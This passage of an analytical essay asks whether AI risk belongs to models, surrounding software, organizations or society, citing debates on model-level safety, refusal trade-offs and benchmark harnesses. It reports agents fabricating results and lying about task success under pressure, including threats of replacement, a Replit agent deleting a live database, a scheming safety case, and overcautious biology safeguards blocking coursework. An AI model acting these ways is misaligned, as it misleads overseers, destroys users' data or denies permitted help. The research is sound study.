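# The unit of analysis for AI risk and opportunity: model, chip or whole socio-technical system

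## What a unit of analysis is, and the candidates for AI

A unit of analysis is the thing a claim is about. In a study of schooling it may be a pupil, a class or a country. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) it may be a trained model, a stock of computer chips, a company, or a whole arrangement of suppliers, machines, staff and institutions. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about which country leads in it, often have different units in mind. Good evidence that a model is safe, for example, may provide very little support for the claim that a hospital has been safer since it bought the model, because that claim is about the hospital.

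The unit of analysis is easy to confuse with the unit of observation, which is what a researcher measures. If a researcher reads individual patients' records to find out whether hospitals became safer, the patient is the unit of observation and the hospital is the unit of analysis.

The unit of analysis is also easy to confuse with the point of intervention, which is the thing a rule or safeguard acts on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* lists data sets, models, organizational processes and professional training as possible places to reduce harm. Laws may act on models, uses or companies (lawyers call rules that a company's own features trigger "entity-based regulation"). The best place to act is not necessarily the thing that explains the harm. A hospital may trace its accidents to thin night staffing and still find that the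 cheapest remedy is a software change.

### One chatbot, described seven ways

Suppose a hospital puts a symptom-checking chatbot on its website. A patient types that his chest has hurt since the morning. The chatbot displays some questions and then a recommendation to come in now, see a doctor this week, or rest at home.

At the bottom are chips, in a data centre that may be hundreds of miles away. The computing power they supply for training or running a model is called compute, and people often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Someone who knows only the chips can estimate how many conversations the hospital could run at once, but can say very little about whether the advice is any good.

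The model is a large file of trained numerical weights that turns inputs into outputs, in this case text into text. By itself it has no website, no record of the patient's last visit and no way to book an appointment. Those are parts of the AI system, which consists of one or more models and the software, tools and permissions that make them usable. The hospital's system includes the written instructions that precede every conversation, a filter that blocks drug doses, and a link to the appointment book. Scaffolding is the engineers' term for the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task.

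The tool in use consists of the AI system, the person using it and that person's situation. A frightened man typing at three in the morning may not mention that the pain runs down his arm, whereas a nurse entering the same case probably would.

The organization is another candidate. Two hospitals can buy the same product but differ in who reads the chatbot's urgent alerts, how soon they read them, and whether managers closed the telephone advice line once the chatbot arrived.

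The AI supply chain is the linked suppliers of materials, equipment, chips, power, data, models and services needed to build and run AI. Misra and Mitra (2024), in *Navigating AI Safety*, use the related term "value chain" for a network of actors, resources and stages. The hospital's vendor might rent a model from a developer, which rents machines from a cloud company, which buys chips. An input that the hospital needs but does not control is a dependency, and it is also a chokepoint if it has few suppliers and no quick substitute. The chain also includes people. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a May 2024 brief from the research institute Data & Society, describe how OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers labelled sexual abuse, violence and racist hate speech so that a program could recognize such text. Studying a hospital that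 later used the product would not reveal that kind of harm.

The widest description includes society, such as insurers that refuse to pay for visits the chatbot advised against, courts that must decide who is liable, and the other hospitals that run the same model and so are exposed to the same mistakes.

A socio-technical system is technology together with the people, organizations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice. The term applies to the tool in use, the hospital, the supply chain and society, so it does not specify where to draw the boundary of the analysis. The seven descriptions are also not nested, because the supply chain crosses hundreds of organizations, and the chips that serve the hospital in the morning may serve a bank in the afternoon.

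### Risk and capacity

Most of the claims at issue concern either what might go wrong or what somebody is able to do.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) consider this too coarse for reducing risk, and they borrow a finer division from the study of natural disasters. The hazard is the source of potential harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is the people and property the eruption could reach. Vulnerability is how badly it would harm them, which depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. With the chatbot, the hazard is wrong advice to rest at home, exposure is the number of patients who consult it, and vulnerability is greater for a patient who lives alone and has no other doctor.

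An AI system can rank high on one of the components of risk (hazard, exposure and vulnerability) and low on another. Zanotti and colleagues give three examples. A program that detects skin cancer carries a high hazard because one misdiagnosis can kill. A system that recommends videos does little harm to any one person but reaches everybody on the platform. A social robot in a care home has few users and seldom injures anyone, but its users are old and frail. These differences affect the choice of unit because much of the hazard may lie in the model, while exposure and vulnerability depend on who uses it and under what conditions. Estimating a model's risk therefore requires assumptions about its users and setting.

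Dan Hendrycks, in a textbook on AI safety, turns the components into a formula, which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reproduce:

Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The sum runs over every hazardous event h, and P(h) is the probability of that event. Flehmig and two fellow engineers object that the formula has no term for the organization. Their example is a station that loads liquid hydrogen onto ships. An AI system there predicts whether leaking gas will pass its flammability limit within 200 seconds, and operators act on the warning. Whether they act well depends on training, trust and safety culture. The engineers therefore multiply the older, simpler expression for risk by a number between 0 and 2. The number is below 1 where people, software and organization fit together and above 1 where they do not.

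The worry is sound, but the multiplier probably counts the same thing twice. An estimate of P(h) that takes the control room into account will already be higher if the staff there are untrained. The problem is that people tend to estimate P(h) from tests of components instead.

Two more terms belong here. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Patients had search engines and a telephone line before the chatbot, and if those were worse at catching heart attacks, the chatbot's marginal risk on that score is negative. Capacity is the amount of useful AI work an actor can actually build and run, and for how long. The hospital's capacity is so many conversations a day, for as long as the vendor stays in business. (Disaster planners use "capacity" for a community's means of coping with a disaster, which is a different idea.)

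### A test for whether a unit is enough

Call the outcome of interest Y, the unit U, and any fact outside the unit C. The unit is sufficient for the outcome if

P(Y | U, C) = P(Y | U) for everything C outside it.

The right-hand side is the probability of the outcome given a full description of the unit, and the left-hand side is the probability given both that description and an outside fact, C. The unit is sufficient if no such fact changes the probability. C must be settled before the outcome, because otherwise a record of the outcome, such as a death certificate, would make every unit look insufficient.

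The chatbot is a sufficient unit of analysis for some outcomes. Suppose a researcher sends it 500 written case descriptions and counts how often it assigns the right level of urgency. Let U be the AI system, including its model, instructions and settings. Once she has a complete description of U, learning which hospital bought the system or whether the nurses like it does not change her forecast of the score. The system needs chips to run, but knowing which ones it uses adds nothing to the forecast apart from small rounding differences. The model alone would not be a sufficient unit, because different instructions could change its answers.

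Now let Y be the event that a patient with a heart attack gets treatment in time, and suppose that two hospitals use the same AI system and see equally many such patients. The numbers here are invented. At one hospital, a nurse telephones everyone the system flags as urgent, and 85% of these patients get treatment in time. At the other, the alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens before morning, and 40% do. Someone who knows only the AI system would estimate 62.5%, which is wrong for both hospitals. Here P(Y | U) is 0.625, while P(Y | U, C) is 0.85 or 0.40 depending on how the hospital handles alerts, so the system is not a sufficient unit. Widening U to include the hospital's routines makes the two probabilities equal in this example, but an ambulance strike would make them differ again.

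The model can still matter after a failed test, because a better model might raise both hospitals' figures. A failed test also does not show where to intervene. The second hospital could hire a night nurse, or the vendor could change the AI system so that it displays the emergency number whenever it flags a case.

A pass can also be misleading. If every hospital in a study had a nurse on the telephone, the inbox would never vary, and the AI system would look sufficient in the data until somebody installed it elsewhere. The whole world passes trivially because it leaves nothing outside. The useful unit is the smallest one that comes close enough to passing for the decision at hand, and it is hard to determine how wide that unit should be.

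### Two errors of level

Statisticians have long known that a conclusion about one unit can be wrong when the evidence concerns another. The classic demonstration is Robinson's (1950) *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. Across individuals, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive but weak, at 0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine larger divisions of the country. Someone inferring individual literacy from these regional figures would wrongly conclude that immigrants were more likely than natives to be able to read.

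For race and illiteracy the sign stayed the same and the size ballooned: 0.203 for persons, 0.773 for states, 0.946 for divisions.

The cause is plain arithmetic. New England had 76,000 Black residents of that age and 244,000 illiterate ones, out of 6.7 million. Those totals fit any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000. The actual number was 4,000, and no amount of work on the totals would have produced it. Robinson also gave the exact relation:

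r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here r_e is the correlation between group percentages, r is the correlation across all people, and r_w is the average correlation among people within each area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two traits cluster by area. r_e alone is not enough to calculate r, because the equation has several unknowns.

The ecological fallacy is inferring facts about members of a group from facts about the group. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates the term to 1958. For example, if hospitals with chatbots have shorter queues, it doesn't follow that patients who use the chatbot wait less. Rich hospitals may buy more of everything, and their queues may be shorter because they have more nurses.

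The reverse is the atomistic fallacy. *Eight characteristics of rigorous multilevel implementation research*, a guide for health researchers, defines it as inferring facts about groups or organizations from associations among individuals. Suppose each patient with doubtful symptoms does better by following the chatbot's advice to come in than by staying at home. The hospital may not do better when thousands follow that advice, because the queue grows and a patient having a heart attack has to wait in it. Inferring the safety of an organization that runs dozens of models from tests of single models follows the same pattern.

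Robinson's own data show that data on individuals are not always sufficient, although many researchers took from him the lesson that only such data are respectable. In 2009 S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues reanalysed his data and, as Harvard Medical School reported, found higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents of states with legal segregation, with the larger effect on Black residents. In the test's terms, U is a person, described by race, and Y is illiteracy. Adding the state's segregation law as C changes the probability of Y, so the individual was not a sufficient unit either. Krieger held that context sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes not at all, and that researchers have to find out which.

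### From coal mines to AI policy

The term "socio-technical" comes from research on British coal mining, where machinery turned out to be too small a unit of analysis. Trist and Bamforth (1951) did the research for the Tavistock Institute, a social research body in London, and published it as *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, reports that productivity lagged behind mechanization and absenteeism averaged 20%. "Longwall" working had enlarged the scale of operations, broken the work into one-man, one-task jobs, and left coordination to supervisors. Bamforth, a former miner, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a seam where small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Output there was high and accidents were infrequent, while the conventional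 faces of the same pit had the industry's usual problems.

Trist concluded that the basic unit should be the whole work system rather than the single job, and that results depended on the fit between people and equipment. One seam is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Better roof control had made a different mining technique possible there, so the technology had changed along with the organization. The men had also proposed the staffing arrangements themselves, which may have made them more motivated. But the case did show that more machinery need not mean more supervision. Later researchers, including Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson, applied this approach to accidents.

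Socio-technical theory has never prescribed a single unit of analysis. Trist wanted studies at the level of the work group, the whole organization and society, and Newcastle University's factsheet *Socio-technical theory* lists six possible units, from the individual to society.

In AI policy, people use the word "socio-technical" even more loosely, and Chen and Metcalf wrote their brief partly to clarify it. They use it to mean that society and technology form one system, so explanations of what a technology does have to examine how the two interact. They still consider technical analysis necessary for finding out whether the code works and meets its specification. Their best example is SepsisWatch, a program at Duke University Hospital that uses machine learning to help clinicians identify and treat sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had thought about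 physicians, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the program and interpreting its output. The researchers who studied it attributed its effectiveness to that labour as well as to the software, though evidence from one hospital cannot show how much each contributed.

Chen and Metcalf also say that this view widens responsibility, so that a developer's duties continue after the product ships. That may well be right, but it needs a further premise. Even if the nurses' work explains why SepsisWatch succeeded, we still need to determine whether the developer, the hospital or a regulator should have planned for that work. This depends on who could have foreseen the problem and who could have fixed it at reasonable cost.

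## Whether safety is a property of the model

AI developers and lawmakers usually look for danger in the trained model. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, reviewed the safety frameworks that leading developers publish. Each sets capability thresholds and commits the company to particular safeguards once a model crosses one. California's law on the most advanced models counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk.

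In March 2024, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by studying a model alone.

### The argument from missing context

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Whether a piece of help does harm usually depends on what the person does with it.
2. The model has no access to that information, because someone with bad intentions can leave it out.
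3. A rule for refusing requests must therefore treat honest and malicious requests alike, and either lets both through or blocks both.
4. For most kinds of misuse, blocking both costs too much.
5. The main defences therefore belong outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output.

Their main example is phishing. An attacker wants an employee to open an infected attachment, so he asks a model for an email saying that a project deadline is close and that she must read the attached document today. Offices send emails like this all the time. The criminal part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refuses to write emails at all. An email scanner can examine the attachment, and engineers have been improving scanners for a couple of decades.

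Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers may one day prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. The argument would hold even then, because a model that followed its rules perfectly would still write the email.

They extend the point to disinformation. Research found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could therefore use a model that produced only accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, returns to phishing and describes a longer attack, in which the attacker scans social media, picks targets, writes messages and exploits the accounts he captures. It argues that no single task is inherently malicious, and that the plan joining the tasks exists only in the attacker's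 own code.

They limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They say that studying models makes sense when the concern is people relying too heavily on bad legal or medical advice. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for AI-made child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and for memorized copyrighted text.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

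Narayanan and Kapoor first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. They added that refusing to generate any nudity is a worthwhile trade-off, while refusing to write any email is not. The model lacks the relevant context in both cases, so missing context alone cannot settle where the defence belongs. The answer depends on how the harm prevented by a blanket refusal compares with the legitimate uses it blocks.

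Those costs fit into a simple inequality. If a model cannot tell honest requests from malicious ones, refusing all requests of a given kind is worthwhile when

p × ΔH > (1 − p) × B

Here p is the share of such requests that come from people who would do harm, B is what an honest user loses from a refusal, and ΔH is the marginal risk per malicious request, compared with the malicious user's next best tool.

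Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive office email comes from a phisher and that a refusal costs an honest user $1 worth of time. Refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents about $10,000 of harm per phishing request, which is implausible when the phisher can write the email himself. Now suppose that one in 10 million questions about growing viruses comes from a would-be terrorist and that a refusal costs an honest biologist $10. Refusing must now prevent $100 million of harm per malicious request, which it would do if a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and an answer would raise the probability of one by 1 in 100,000. People who disagree about refusals in biology mostly disagree about how much an answer would raise that probability.

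Narayanan and Kapoor want every decision about releasing a model to be based on its marginal risk, taking existing defences into account. They and their colleagues found that the marginal risk of openly released models was low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. But marginal risk must be measured against a fixed baseline. If six releases in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 10%, none looks alarming compared with the one before, but together they raise the number by 77%.

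### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. This is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of it, since they say that training models to refuse and testing them for weaknesses are not useless.

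But O'Keefe defines "model property" by where it makes sense to act, so his reply concerns where to intervene. Someone could agree with him and still hold that a description of the model does little to predict how much harm will follow. Supporters of governing AI through models, whose case the Knight First Amendment Institute summarizes, likewise argue that acting at training and release can reduce the risks of later uses. This is efficient because a developer trains a model once and thousands of organizations then use it. Defending the model as a unit of analysis requires showing that something about it stays the same across those organizations.

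### What travels with the weights

Every deployment of a model runs a copy of the same weights, so a flaw in the weights is present everywhere. Singhal, who rejects the model as the unit for judging safety, concedes this. In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, and one may catch another's mistake. But a skewed instruction to the people who rate a model's answers during training can cause what reliability engineers call a common-mode failure, affecting every deployment at once unless something downstream catches the error.

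The argument from missing context is also weaker when nobody is trying to misuse the model. In 2025, a user of the coding service Replit reported that its AI agent had fabricated data and test results and deleted a live database. The user had no reason to hide his purposes. If a model tends to produce false reports of its own work, those reports will mostly mislead honest customers.

Some of the best evidence on whether models have stable tendencies of this kind comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *DecepEval* used 1,532 tasks in two versions, a routine one and one that added an inducement such as a threat of replacement, a reward, a lack of checking or a conflicting instruction. The facts and tools were otherwise identical. An answer counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the information the agent had, for instance by reporting a successful download when the tool's output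 showed that the file did not exist. The table gives the deception rates of four of the nine models, first in the routine version and then with the inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
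| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |

These results give some support to both sides. The setting has a large effect, since inducements on long tasks raised the rate by an average of 56 percentage points across the nine models. The kind of work matters too, since DeepSeek V4-Pro had the highest induced rate of the nine on tool use and the second lowest on coding. But the models also differ a good deal in identical settings.

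An employer can sometimes tell which of two models would deceive less often without knowing the workplace. Let w be the share of the employer's long tasks that carry an inducement. Grok's deception rate is then 3.1 + 96.6w per cent, and Sonnet's is 53.1 + 25.5w per cent. Grok deceives less often when w is below about 0.70, and Sonnet does when w is above it, so ranking these two requires knowing the workplace. GPT 5.6-Sol, however, has a lower rate than either at every value of w. An employer could therefore rank Sol and Sonnet for such work without knowing w, provided that the inducements in the test resemble the real ones.

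In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, partly because a system has to prove itself in less critical work before anyone gives it consequential decisions. They treat deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and deployment. But Grok 4.5's deception rate on routine long tasks was only 3.1%, so it would have looked excellent after a trial on such tasks, yet it deceived almost every time once the inducements appeared. A trial on less critical work is good protection only if it includes the pressures the model will face later.

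Other experiments find differences between models. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) covers eight service domains. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 had deception rates near zero in most of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two other models deceived across many. The domains with the most deception varied by model. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game in which some players hold private information and nobody tells them to lie. When the uninformed players knew that one of the group was informed, deception fell in six of eight models but stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The researchers speculate that training gives models such dispositions, which would appear wherever similar incentives arise. This is plausible, but results from a game cannot establish it.

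There are two reasons to be careful with all of these results. First, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, a model may treat an artificial scenario as a cue to play a part, and its false statements are then not necessarily lies. Second, deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. When *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reworded questions, sampled fresh answers and disturbed the models' internal activity, deceptive answers often flipped to honest ones, while honest answers mostly held. One deceptive answer is therefore weak evidence of a settled tendency, and rates over hundreds of tasks are much better evidence.

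### Glass, keys and exact copies

Philosophers call a tendency of this sort a disposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "capability" and "tendency" among the other words for it. The standard example is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because it would break if something did.

A glass's fragility seems to be intrinsic, meaning that it depends only on the glass, so an exact copy would be fragile too. David Lewis and several other philosophers held that all dispositions are intrinsic. Jennifer McKitrick disagreed in a 2003 paper, "A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions". A key that can open a certain front door loses that power if a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself hasn't changed. Two identical keys could therefore differ in what they can open, which makes the power extrinsic.

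Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defends the older view, partly on the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. Someone who agrees with him can say that the key still has the power to open any lock of a certain shape, but the house no longer has such a lock.

Both sides can describe the same facts about AI, so we don't need to decide who is right, and the copy test is useful either way. Suppose one copy of a model's weights is on a disconnected computer and another is on a computer connected to a hospital's network. The description "would write working attack code if someone asked for it and supplied the usual tools" is like fragility, because it is true of both copies or of neither. "Could break into this hospital's records" is like the power to open the front door, because it may be true only of the second copy and stops being true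 if the hospital repairs its software.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the extrinsic side into a formula. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the weights, S the scaffolding and C the context, including users and oversight. In their example, two clinics use the same weights, but only one has software that makes the model ask about medication and allergies before it answers, so testing M alone cannot determine B.

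That is correct, but the weights still fix a great deal. They fix how the model would respond in each possible setting, and this whole pattern of responses is the same for every copy. For a harmful behaviour b, the expected harm is

Σ q(s) × P(b | M, s) × h(b, s)

where the sum runs over settings s (scaffolding and context together), q(s) is how often a setting arises, P(b | M, s) is the probability that the model produces the behaviour there, and h(b, s) is the harm that follows. Only the middle term belongs to the model. In the comparison of Grok with Sonnet, w was playing the part of q.

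In ordinary use, "dangerous" covers all three terms, so it is more like the key than the glass. But if P(b | M, s) is practically zero in every realistic setting, so is the expected harm, whatever the other two terms are. A model that cannot help with a bioweapon is safe in that respect wherever anyone installs it, so the model is a sufficient unit of analysis here. Showing that a capable model is safe is much harder, because the other two terms then matter.

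Singhal goes further and denies that "rogueness" is a property of the model at all, since the same behaviour may break one company's policy and comply with another's. Singhal is right that the label depends on the policy. But a driver who would do 90 kilometres an hour down any street has that tendency whatever the speed limit is, and people who fear rogue models mostly fear the models' tendencies.

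The software around the model is not sufficient by itself either. Vishwarupe and colleagues also compared three models under four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the answer raised one model's score on that behavior to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws on engineers' experience of judging parts and whole machines, which long predates language models, to separate two kinds of safety work. Upstream safety concerns what a general model can do, and which controls its developer can add, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Downstream safety concerns a particular system in a particular place. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it touches frail people who move unpredictably. If the same robot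 works in a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

Downstream engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose, and trace the failures that could cause it. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Upstream work starts from capabilities and relies on tests. McDermid and colleagues observe that some attacks on AI safeguards succeed in tens of per cent of attempts, whereas a downstream target might be one unsafe failure in a million hours. They decline to call that attack success rate unacceptable, because whether it is acceptable depends on the use.

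Car engineers have a standard that allows them to analyse a component separately from any vehicle. In one such case, the component was a flat electric motor. A car might have a motor at each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or only one or two at the back, and analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

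It can be unclear which unit a safety case covers. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, which means to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails. This matters because an argument from inability has to hold for everything the model will be connected to.

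McDermid and colleagues want upstream findings to inform downstream analysis. Upstream researchers know, for example, that models often do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. A downstream engineer assessing a self-driving car that moves from France to Germany can then check whether the road signs are the same size, so that the car detects them at the same distance. McDermid and colleagues also see upstream safety as a field in its own right. Some dangers belong to no single application, such as the theft of a model's weights or the simultaneous failure of booking systems across every form of transport.

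This seems the most useful of the proposed divisions, partly because it makes clear who should do what. A maritime regulator can judge an AI program that plans voyages, but it lacks the legal powers and staff to investigate risks beyond shipping. A hospital is in a similar position, so someone upstream has to do the testing that neither can do.

### The 2024 argument and the models of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote when most people used language models through a chat box. Their first step, that harm depends on use, is still sound. Their claim that the model lacks the context has weakened most, because an agent that remembers earlier sessions and works with files, email and a browser may have much of that context. If a phisher has one agent write the email and build the fake login page, the evidence of his purpose is all in one record.

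An attacker can still split the work between accounts or models, and he can lie. The narrower claim that he chooses what context the model receives still holds. Honest users have no such reason to hide anything, so for accidents, missing context is now largely a design problem. *AI as Normal Technology* objects to supplying more context because giving a model extensive personal information breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access it needs, and creates more data for thieves to steal. But someone who has given an agent access to their mailbox to get work done has already taken on much of that risk.

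The developer of a closed model can also look for misuse across a whole account. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that judging hundreds of queries together is far easier than judging each one as it arrives. This defence is not in the weights, and developers cannot use it when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

Developers still have to balance missing misuse against blocking innocent requests. A 2026 commentary, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, complains that the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. This is one critic's account and gives no error rate, but it describes the kind of problem the 2024 essay predicted. By the inequality above, the safeguards may still have been worthwhile if ΔH was large enough.

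Estimates of marginal risk can also go out of date within months. In biology, estimates of ΔH have risen. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that information on pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a review in December 2024 found no immediate risk from current language models, but by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its "high risk" level, and in May Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53-fold.

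Kapoor and Narayanan now have another argument for putting the main defences outside the model, and this one does not depend on context. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say that openly downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a model delays attackers by months at most. They would rather spend on lasting defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding software flaws before attackers do. They also admit that the United States government has so far done little of this. These defences reduce no risk until they are built, and a few months' delay matters more to an organization that has not yet prepared. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals and small government agencies as having too little protection, and for some of those a model's refusal may be the only obstacle an attacker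 meets this year.

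## What tools, computing time and users add to a model

In the formula B = f(M, S, C), behaviour depends on the model, the scaffolding and the context, but the formula doesn't show how much each matters. Researchers can find out by holding the weights fixed and changing either the scaffolding or the context. Comparing scaffolding takes fairly few resources, and there are now many such comparisons. Studying the effect of users takes weeks of people's time, so there are few good trials.

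### The same weights under different software

When an agent fixes a bug, the scaffolding (many engineers say "harness") picks the files the model will read, runs the commands it writes, pastes the results back into its input, shortens the record when it grows too long, and controls when to retry and when to stop. Doing any of these badly can make the agent fail at a task the model could otherwise have done.

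*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares scores for the same model with different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems from real software projects, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On an older version of the test, changing only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. By comparison, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances in models.

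More computing time per question can help in two ways. The simpler one is to let the model try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent, and something reliable can recognize a success, then the chance of solving the problem in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and it helps the user only if someone can identify the correct answer. Both conditions often fail. Attempts by one model tend to share the same mistakes, and answers outside programming and mathematics are seldom easy to check. For example, a patient who got ten different diagnoses from the same chatbot would have little way of knowing which, if any, was right.

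The other way is to let the model reason longer before it answers. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with the model s1-32B. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", and it continued. With no change to the weights, its score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems. Legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training do not account for such gains.

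Using more computation does not reliably improve results, however. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a public benchmark on which one model scored 57.8% under one harness and 52.1% under another, even though the second harness fed the model 65 times as much text.

The model still matters considerably, despite such figures. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, covered nine models. No harness moved the average score by more than 0.7 points, while the best and worst models were 27.2 points apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled results from many benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses.

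Some of the large effects are also partly artefacts. In one study that *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes, a single model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five harnesses. But one of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the researchers were partly measuring the quality of the connection. Chance also contributes to the measured differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 simulated customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as four tasks, but the noise in a single run was about two tasks.

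Average scores can also hide a scaffold's effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves, even when the total stays about the same. It also measured how consistent the ranking of models is across scaffolds. The reliability score was 0.85 on one benchmark and only 0.15 on another, although the low figure is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.58).

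The model alone is nearly enough to predict average scores when every harness is competent and properly connected, but it is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete a particular job. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score with a clumsy harness is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and someone else may soon build a better harness.

### Patients with a chatbot

The best-known trial to test models both alone and with users is by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, released as a preprint in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command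 R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and worse at naming conditions.

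The 60-point gap in naming conditions is striking, but a patient mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital. There the gap was only about 12 points, partly because the models weren't very good at this even alone, a weakness that better users would not have fixed.

The transcripts help to explain the larger gap. In about half of a small sample of conversations, the user's opening message left out important information. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations, about twice as often as users' final answers did. Very roughly, half of the loss came before the condition appeared in the model's replies and half came afterwards.

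All three models date from 2024, and the published trial tested none of their successors. A newer chatbot that asked users, without being told to, about symptoms they had left out could remove much of the first loss. It is less clear whether it would also help people choose the right suggestion when the chatbot gives wrong ones too.

### Programmers on their own projects

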